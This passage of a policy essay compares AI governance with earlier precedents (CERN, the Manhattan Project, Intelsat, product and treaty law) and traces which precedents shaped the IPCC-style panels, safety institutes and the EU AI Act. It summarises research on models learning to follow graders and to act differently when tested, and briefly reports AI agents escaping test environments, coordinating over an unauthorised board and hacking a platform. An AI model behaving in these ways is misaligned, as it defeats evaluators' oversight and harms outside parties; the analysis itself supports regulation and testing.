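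These are good reasons to let most AI products go on sale without approval, since a bad translation app does limited damage and its maker can fix it. They are much weaker where the harm would be large and irreversible, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, because learning from use means accepting some failures.

The internet is also a poor example of dealing with harm afterwards, because Section 230 stopped many injured people from suing the platforms. AI Now Institute adds that victims may not know a company used AI on them, that it can be hard to prove which part of a system caused the harm, and that large technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. Stronger liability and higher fines would help with ordinary harms but would do less to deter a catastrophe, because a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, even if its model causes $5 trillion of damage.

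## Pooling research: CERN or the Manhattan Project

Besides regulating and certifying what companies build, governments could pay for AI research themselves. People usually cite two precedents for this, both from physics. CERN is an open laboratory that many countries share, while the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime programme under the US Army.

### Three projects with one name

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017. People have since used the name for at least three different projects.

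- **Shared computing for researchers.** CLAIRE wants publicly owned AI infrastructure for research that is not yet commercial. LAION's petition was similar.
- **A joint safety laboratory.** Chatham House describes a body that would coordinate international safety research. It would have its own data centres, and staff to manage relations with commercial laboratories. Marcus, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, also favours a laboratory for safety.
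- **One project to build the most advanced models.** Haydn Belfield's version, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, would bring frontier training runs together in one facility. (He has also proposed a partnership limited to the United States and its allies.)

Even the third project could take several forms. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage points out that it could replace the existing companies or work alongside them, and could sell its results in various ways. He slightly prefers "CERN for AI" to "Manhattan Project for AI", but finds both terms vague.

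### How CERN works

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires members to pay according to national income and gives each one vote in the governing council. The 25 members owe about 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN. Germany pays 20% of this and Estonia 0.17%. The large payers have some protection in the finance committee. To pass, its recommendation on the latest annual report needed votes from a majority of states, and those states had to pay at least 51% of the contributions. The 21 smallest payers together contribute 42%, so they could not have passed it alone.

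CERN's treaty makes its funding fairly dependable. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a collider larger than CERN's Large Hadron Collider after spending about $2 billion on it. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider the next year, started it in 2008 and expect to use it, with upgrades, until about 2041. They are discussing a successor and aim to decide by 2028 whether to build it, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

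CERN's founders also chose a subject that was easy to share, the part of nuclear physics with the least military value. The convention limits the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research and lets members withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, argues that the American physicist Isidor Rabi won US support partly because a laboratory without reactors would advance science without helping Europeans build bombs. Seifert admits that the account is partly guesswork, but it fits the convention, which provides for particle accelerators and not for reactors.

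The countries that founded CERN were also not rivals on the scale of the United States and China. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined, and in 2024 CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia because of the war in Ukraine.

### Comparing the budgets

CERN spent 1.4 billion Swiss francs in 2025 (*Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year*, CERN, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026 (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree help erase $1 trillion*, Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is up to about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, and at $1.25 to the franc, it would take them about 18 hours to spend as much as CERN did in 2025.

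This comparison overstates the gap, since the $828 billion is the companies' total capital spending, which also covers things like warehouses and rockets. But even if only a tenth of it went to frontier AI, CERN's budget would match only about eight days of that AI spending.

With the same budget, a university could buy about 58,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each, if it spent nothing on buildings or electricity. That is more than enough for the 90-day training run in the earlier estimate, but only about 3% of what OpenAI alone had.

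A laboratory that tried to compete with the companies would need far more money than CERN gets. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a European one would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. That is about a third of the budget for the EU's entire seven-year research programme, according to the think tank's *EU needs a CERN moment*. But the annual cost, about $13 billion, is what Amazon invests in three weeks. The think tank proposes raising part of the money from private partners, technology licences and renting out computers, which would give the laboratory commercial interests that CERN mostly avoids.

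An AI laboratory's equipment would also go out of date much faster than CERN's. The Large Hadron Collider is still valuable after 18 years because nobody has built a more powerful one. If the AI laboratory bought €10 billion of chips and replaced them every five years, the replacements would cost €2 billion a year, which is more than CERN's annual budget. The laboratory's rivals would be adding chips as well as replacing old ones.

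### Which project the precedent supports

| Feature of CERN | Shared computing | Safety laboratory | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members can't afford the equipment alone | True of universities | Partly true, but it also needs companies' models | Several companies can already afford it |
| It publishes its results | Mostly possible | Possible for methods, risky for some findings | Could give dangerous capabilities to everyone |
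| It does no military work | Fairly easy to promise | Harder, as it would test for cyber and biological weapons | Very hard, as the models would have military uses |
| Its main machine lasts for decades | No | No | No |

CERN is a good precedent for shared academic computing. The main difference is that a single site is less important for AI, because researchers can use a distant data centre from their desks, whereas physicists need to bring their particles together in one place. The EU's scientific advisers proposed a distributed institute, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*.

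CERN is a partial precedent for an international AI safety laboratory. As at CERN, scientists from many countries could work together and publish their work, in this case on ways to test models. But CERN owns its accelerators, while the models that most need testing belong to companies. The laboratory would need a law or a contract to access them, and it would have to keep some findings secret, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards.

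*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research would do little to change this. That seems too strong, because inspectors don't yet have a proven way to check what a data centre has computed, and regulators don't have good tests for dangerous capabilities. Both are research problems that companies have limited reason to solve for a regulator.

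CERN's record offers little support for the frontier project. Publishing the project's models would spread any dangers they carried, while keeping them secret would sacrifice the openness that made CERN easy to join. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier studied CERN's history and structure and concluded that a CERN for AI was unlikely to work. He thinks a panel like the one on climate change is more feasible.

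### The Manhattan Project in American policy

The Manhattan Project seems to suit frontier AI better because it was designed for secrecy. The US Army ran it from 1942, with British and Canadian help. It cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money, and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. Private companies such as DuPont did much of the work, but the government owned the main plants and the weapons.

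American officials have used the comparison for two years. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. His department also posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

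In November 2025 Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, and to identify at least 20 scientific challenges for it. *Likening Trump’s AI mission to Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, objects that the government owned the bomb project but would be "a mere tenant" of technology companies in the Genesis Mission.

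The objection is right about ownership. Poneman (2024) had already pointed out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main developers, investments and intellectual property in AI are private. The Genesis Mission also has many goals and no enemy to beat by a set date. In practice it is closer to the shared computing that CLAIRE wants, but it serves one country's laboratories and their corporate partners.

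A real Manhattan Project for AI would be a much larger step. The government would have to take over the leading companies, or outspend them and hire their staff. In 1942 there was no atomic bomb industry, so the Army could start a state monopoly without closing one down. The Army also had a clear goal. Physicists already understood fission well enough to know roughly what a bomb would require, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory for a superintelligent system and might not agree on when they had built one.

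Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else carried on. A crash programme for AI might be just as hard to stop if its rival turned out to be further behind than expected.

### How well the secrecy worked

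Toby Ord's 2022 study found that the Manhattan Project leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Ord expects even an AI project with security as strict as at Los Alamos to leak its key ideas at a similar rate. Even with Fuchs's design, the Soviet Union needed years to produce the plutonium, whereas a thief who had a finished model's weights would face no such delay.

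Secrecy also has drawbacks when it works. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work the same review covers, argue that it can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that international cooperation requires. Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried before the war to persuade colleagues not to publish research on fission, is slightly more favourable to secrecy. She found that he had limited or ambiguous success, although his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. A government should therefore not count on secrecy to keep a long lead, though this is no reason for an AI developer to leave its weights unprotected.

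Gibbons, writing in September 2026, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to the Manhattan Project framing, to safety and to who is in command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies similarly decide alone whether to release models. The harm from a release, however, comes later, from how other people use the model. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving individuals so much responsibility. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would take away that time.

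Her point about individuals also counts against a state monopoly, which would take the decision away from company heads but could leave it with the president. According to polling Gibbons cites, most Americans are already uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons.

### Votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that Brundage mentions as another possible analogy, avoided some of these problems. The United States and ten other countries founded it in 1964 to run a global communications network. Members received votes according to how much they invested. The American member, a private company called Comsat that Congress had created, began with 61% of the votes.

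Intelsat's other members accepted American control at first because the United States had the rockets and the technology. They renegotiated the arrangement in 1971. From 1973 a member's investment depended on how much it used the network, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. A separate assembly gave each country one vote on more general matters. Intelsat operated as a treaty organisation until 2001, when its members turned it into a private company.

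This is a more realistic model than CERN for a joint frontier project. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and would be unlikely to accept one vote in 25. Weighted votes would let it lead at first, and a cap on its share would give its partners a reason to stay. Comsat also shows that a company can represent a country in a treaty organisation, which would matter where companies own the computers.

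Intelsat's members were sharing something much less dangerous than AI, though. They could measure their use of the satellites in telephone calls and television broadcasts, and none could use its share to dominate the others. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AI version of Intelsat might stop allies from duplicating one another's work, but it probably wouldn't change the race with China.

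### What Europe is building

In February 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan "akin to" a CERN for AI, with €20 billion of EU funding, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Its two main results are AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) and a research initiative called AI for Science. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the Commission planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion.

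Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argue that neither resembles CERN. They lead CAIRNE, a European network of AI laboratories that has campaigned for a CERN-like centre, so they have an interest in the answer. They attribute CERN's success to factors including its treaty, its independence from industry and from the Commission, its long-term public funding and its concentration in one place. They see AI for Science as largely a bundle of calls for grant applications.

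The gigafactories would cost about as much as the single laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposed, but the money would be spread over seven sites, at about €4.3 billion each. That division makes them a poor way to catch up with the leading companies, but it matters much less for academic computing, where seven good data centres could serve researchers as well as one. Researchers need to know how much time they will get on the machines and at what price. When the plan was announced, Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations raised with Research Professional News the more basic question of how the centres would be run.

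## Checking for features of AI that no precedent shares

Product testing, certification, treaties and controls on materials have each worked for some earlier technology, partly because of facts that people at the time took for granted. Drug regulators, for example, never had to consider whether a pill would behave differently during a trial than afterwards. A feature matrix can easily miss such facts because nobody thinks to include them.

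### The assumption test

The test applies to each mechanism still on the shortlist.

1. Write down what has to be true for the mechanism to work, in a form that evidence could contradict. "AI is like an aircraft" is too vague. "The model on sale is the one the regulator tested" is specific enough.
2. Look for AI systems that contradict the statement, and note which kinds they are.
3. Find out whether the older technology ever contradicted it too. If so, someone may already have found a remedy.
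4. Drop the mechanism, repair it, or keep it for the kinds of AI where the assumption holds.

DNA screening, for example, works only if dangerous orders have to go through a supplier. Requests to a closed model have to go through its provider, but people can run open-weight models themselves, so screening requests is worth keeping only for closed models.

### Products that respond to the test

Regulators who test a product assume that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company admitted in 2015 it had programmed to emit less during official tests than on the road. The European Union later added tests on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the difference on purpose, but an AI model can learn during training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

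In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another model, decides which of a model's attempts earn a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models learn to follow the grader even when users or developers want something else. In one example, a model had to produce a random odd number, but it answered 4 when a stray note in the material indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

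For the main experiment, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one of two equivalent coding styles and that the developer preferred the other. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. With only one copy, a change in style might have meant only that the documents had drawn attention to that style. The researchers therefore compared how often the two copies used the same style to see whose preference the model followed. If one copy used it 70% of the time and the other 30%, for example, the gap would be 40 percentage points.

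Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against developers instead, the gap stayed small throughout. The researchers also tested their method on a different model that others had deliberately trained to exploit its grader. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. A late version of o3 was much more likely than an early one to adjust its honesty to what it had learned about the grader. This doesn't show that commercial models behave the same way, since the researchers had implanted the beliefs and the versions had no safety training. But the increase during training is a bad sign for regulators, because AI companies are using more reinforcement learning.

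Suppose 10% of the models a regulator tests are dangerous, and safe models pass 95% of the time while dangerous ones pass 20% of the time. A model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models learn to give the answers the grader rewards and also pass 95% of the time, that chance stays at 10% and the regulator learns nothing from the test. Millions more test conversations would not help, because the rule of three works only if the trials resemble real use.

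A failed test is still informative, however. If a model gives dangerous help while someone is testing it, the regulator has learned something important.

### Certificates for a changing product

Certification relies on the product staying much the same after approval, but an AI customer can connect a model to new tools in an afternoon. A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, because many models do better when given more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do. On that figure, if a regulator spent $100 on each test task, the developer could spend $1 million per task on the same model. The certificate might then be badly wrong about what the model can do for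 its developer, even if it is accurate for public use.

What a model can do on the day of the test is also becoming harder to establish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that month, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data, and a regulator with less access would find it even harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

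### Inputs that do not stay constant

Controls on materials are based on the assumption that a dangerous project will need about as much of the material next year as it does now. That is true of plutonium but not of compute. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance is already falling, and new evidence suggests that it might start to fall faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. An inspector who counted only Anthropic's chips would therefore have missed the acceleration.

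METR did not measure how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling. But suppose that rate also doubled, from tenfold every two years to tenfold every year. After two years, a regulator who had set a threshold at 10²⁶ operations would have to lower it to 10²⁴, instead of 10²⁵, to catch an equally capable model. Training with 10²⁴ operations would take about 320 H100s for 90 days, compared with the earlier estimate of 32,000 for 10²⁶, and far more organisations can afford 320.

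### Treaties and the pace of research

Negotiators who spend ten years on a treaty assume that the technology they are regulating will still be recognisable when they finish. Nuclear weapons changed a great deal between 1945 and 1970, but they did not help to design their successors, whereas AI now does a growing share of AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

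METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without that assistance. At double the pace, a six-year assessment cycle like the IPCC's would cover 12 years of progress at the old rate.

The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the new pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, and it was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are reasons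 to want a second study at another company, but a treaty team would still be unwise to assume the old pace.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people exaggerate how exceptional AI is. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

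Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not produce equally sudden change in hospitals or law firms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology.

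Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They want to know how trials could safely become faster, and they call for "dramatic institutional change". They also doubt that AI can yet do research by itself. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

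Electricity is the best precedent for this view. The dynamo dates from the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it, according to DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light (Buteau, *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*).

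The delay had a physical cause. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners who replaced the engine with one large motor gained little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, though this often required a new building. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David linked roughly half of that increase to electric motors, but he warned against taking the parallel with computers too literally.

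Early figures on AI follow a similar pattern. Narayanan cites estimates that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI keeps spreading gradually into work, school inspectors, medical regulators and courts should have time to adapt their rules, as their predecessors did for electricity. Slow change can still hurt the people it affects. The IMF (2025) gives the example of the hand-loom weavers of the Industrial Revolution, who worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages as power looms took over their trade.

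### Where the electricity comparison is weakest

The comparison with electrification is weakest inside AI companies. Factory owners had to wait for new buildings before they got much out of electric motors, and using the motors did not automatically lead to better ones. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, which may speed up the arrival of the next one. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings this way. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away.

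Narayanan replies that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects that people will keep doing the work that is hard to specify, and that this will continue to limit the pace. His reply is persuasive about lines of code but less so about METR's estimate of how quickly the models improved, although the benchmarks favour the well-defined tasks that AI does best.

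The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their forecasts. Narayanan accepts that people could lose control if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop without human involvement, and considers that loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. A regulator would then need to define the loop, and Lorica also asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a tool that a criminal can adopt in a day. The history of electricity is therefore a good guide to how rules for workplaces and schools might develop, but it gives no reason to think governments have decades to prepare for an AI-assisted attack.

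Makrehchi suggests five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies:

- Simple trends still predict how well new models perform.
- AI systems do not materially improve their own training without human oversight.
- Audits and incident reports reduce harm.
- Compute, energy and data still limit progress.
- Labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years and are not overwhelmed within months.

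The self-improvement test is the closest to failing. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already significantly improving AI research, so the result now depends on how much of that research people still oversee.

### Drop, repair or keep

| Mechanism | Keep it for | Repair it by | Drop it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Finding faults, and checking narrow products | Examining models during training and after release | Sole proof that a frontier model is safe |
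| Certification | Products whose maker controls every change | Naming the version, tools and compute covered, with an expiry date | A guarantee about open weights |
| Input controls | The largest training runs | Reviewing the threshold at least once a year | A way to stop people running copied models |
| Treaties | Promises that do not depend on the state of the technology | Letting members revise technical limits without a new treaty | A place for fixed technical numbers |

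Dropping a mechanism makes sense when the assumption behind it can fail unnoticed and people would keep relying on the mechanism. This could happen with a certificate for open weights, because the certifier would not know what users had changed. Keeping a mechanism for only some kinds of AI requires a boundary that officials can apply. They could apply "products that only the maker can update", but not "models that do not change their behavior when tested", because tests can't establish which models those are.

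Højmark and colleagues recommend checking during training, not only after release, for a model's tendency to follow the grader. An examiner could then see whether the tendency grows from one version to the next. Examiners would need access to unfinished models, which companies guard closely.

Treaties are easier to repair because they can copy a procedure from the Montreal Protocol. If its members can't reach consensus on tightening the limits for a chemical the treaty already covers, they can do so by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without further ratification. An AI treaty could revise a compute threshold the same way. Some promises don't need updating as models improve, such as an agreement to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

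Makrehchi would use ordinary standards, audits and liability for most AI, and reserve capability thresholds, staged release and shutdown mechanisms for extreme uses. This division fits the evidence better than classing all AI as normal or all of it as exceptional. But someone still has to notice when a system moves from one group to the other, which can happen when a customer gives a general-purpose model a new tool.

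Every change that adapts a precedent to AI also makes the precedent weaker evidence. Aviation's safety record is evidence for certificates that cover a stable design for decades. A certificate that expires every three months is more like a car's regular roadworthiness test, so a proposal to use one for AI needs evidence of how well those tests have worked.

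## Tracing which precedents shaped the institutions built since 2023

Governments and companies have already adapted several precedents to AI, so the results of these adaptations can be compared with what people expected from the precedents. But a new institution's successes and failures can be attributed to a precedent only if the founders actually used it, which is harder to establish than it looks.

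### What counts as evidence of influence

Resemblance is weak evidence that a precedent shaped a newer institution, because people with similar problems often arrive at similar designs. Almost any international expert panel will have a chair, members from many countries and a published report, even if its founders never thought about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The evidence is stronger if the founders named the precedent before they started building, copied a procedure too unusual to have been invented independently, or hired the same people or used the same office.

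Suppose that before looking at the evidence, we think there is a 30% chance that the founders copied a certain precedent. The table shows how much each kind of evidence should raise that figure. The numbers in the two middle columns are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if they copied | Chance of finding it if they didn't | Chance that they copied, once it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| General resemblance | 90% | 60% | 39% |
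| Founders named the precedent | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| A peculiar procedure matches | 50% | 2% | 91% |

Resemblance hardly moves the estimate, because it would probably be there anyway.

Founders' statements can mislead too, since politicians like glamorous comparisons. Donald Trump's order for the Genesis Mission invoked the Manhattan Project, but it set up something closer to shared computing for researchers. Naming a precedent is therefore stronger evidence of its influence when the new institution also adopts some of its procedures.

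### Two panels modelled on the IPCC

The International AI Safety Report clearly drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A week before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak said he would propose a global panel of experts inspired by the IPCC. The countries at the summit agreed, and Yoshua Bengio became the chair. As with the IPCC, governments nominate experts, and the authors review existing research without making policy recommendations.

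The founders dropped the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments and let the writers decide the final text. This made the report much faster to produce. An interim version came out in May 2024, six months after the summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. However, a government that has not approved the text can easily distance itself from it. The United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition, according to Time magazine. Line-by-line approval might have made that more awkward, although the United States has also announced that it is leaving the IPCC.

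The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and there is strong evidence that the IPCC influenced its design. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, recommended the panel and cited the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation as precedents. The Assembly asked the panel for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is almost word for word how the IPCC describes its own work. The panel also has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, as is common in the IPCC's working groups.

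Governments gave up control of the text here too. The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates from an open call, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved the list as a whole by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals, and their remit excludes military AI.

The panel has worked quickly so far. It presented a preliminary report in July, five months after the vote, and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). It has also begun to publish short briefs on single subjects. A September brief, described in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), covered an incident in July in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised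 message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A November brief covered testing AI in languages that its developers neglect.

Short briefs suit AI better than a six-year cycle. But people outside OpenAI had noticed the July incident, and the panel has no right to examine models or incidents that companies do not disclose.

The Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance along with the panel, so that scientists would report through one body and governments would talk in another. The IPCC and the climate negotiations divide the work in the same way, but the Dialogue doesn't negotiate a treaty. Its first session brought governments, technology companies, academics and campaigners to Geneva for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). In this it is more like the Internet Governance Forum,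 a yearly UN meeting since 2006 where similar groups discuss the internet without making binding decisions. Resemblance is the only evidence that the Forum was a precedent. The Dialogue has clearly succeeded in attracting participants. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, noted that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

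### The disputed origins of the safety institutes

At Bletchley, Sunak also announced that AI laboratories would give governments early access to their systems, although *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the announcement as light on details. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test these systems. In May 2024, leaders at a summit in Seoul agreed to build a network of such institutes, according to *AI companies make safety promise at Seoul summit* (B360, 2024).

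People disagree about where this design came from. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) groups the institutes with proposals that treat AI as critical infrastructure, to be tested and certified like nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines. It cites the institutes' work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in high-risk industries developed safety cases, so the institutes do have a link to those industries, but only through this one method. Nuclear and aviation regulators can refuse permission, while the British institute says it is not a regulator and relies on companies to give it access.

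The British government cited a different precedent, the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, as the model for the taskforce it announced in April 2023, which later became the institute. The resemblance is in how they were managed, since both had a leader from the investment world who reported to the prime minister, and both hired outsiders quickly. The vaccine precedent explains how Britain set up a technical team within months, but not what the team should do.

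The United States put its AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which began in 1901 as the national laboratory for weights and measures. National measurement laboratories regularly measure the same object and compare their results, and the network's members have similarly run joint tests of AI models. The names have also shifted toward measurement and standards. In 2025 Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

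Much of the British and American institutes' daily work probably comes from the AI industry, while older technologies had more influence on how governments organised and justified it. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research, and the American one hired Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and founded the research centre from which METR split off. The institutes adopted tests that AI companies and their outside evaluators already used, such as trying to get dangerous help out of a model.

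This mixture has worked fairly well for finding faults. By late 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it tried to break, but it had no power to keep any of them off the market.

### The EU AI Act and product safety law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so it had chosen the Act's main precedent, EU product safety law, two years before the arguments of 2023. The influence is visible in the Act's procedures. A company that wants to sell a lift or a toy in the European Union has to show that the product meets legal requirements, usually by following technical standards written by European standards bodies. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. For some products, an independent "notified body" has to check the evidence first. The AI Act uses the same steps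 and terms for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think the Act draws on several analogies, treating AI sometimes as a product, sometimes as infrastructure and sometimes as an intermediary like a social media platform. They trace its risk tiers to the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose dangers depend on where people use it. That is possible, but product law is enough to explain the tiers, because European product law already sorted medical devices into risk classes and the Act's drafters were working from it.

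The drafters loosened the precedent by letting companies check their own systems for most high-risk uses outside regulated products. They also extended it to cover harm to fundamental rights, which a lift inspector never has to measure. A standard for how a hiring system should treat applicants is much harder to write than one for how much load a cable must hold, and the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline.

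Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products covered by other safety laws on 2 August 2027. Six days before the first date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Lobbying against the Act's costs played a part, but companies would also have had to comply without the standards meant to set out how. European product law leaves technical detail to standards, and this works well only when engineers know what the standards should contain.

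The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 and didn't require a committee to set an acceptable level first.

Product law was even less useful for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. EU negotiators added separate rules for them in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. None of these rules come from toy safety law, and the compute threshold looks more like an input control.

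China also adapted an existing law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The registration procedure comes from rules made a year earlier for algorithms that recommend videos and news, and the 2023 rules refer to those earlier rules by name. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see this as treating AI like an online platform.

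### Human rights treaties and export controls

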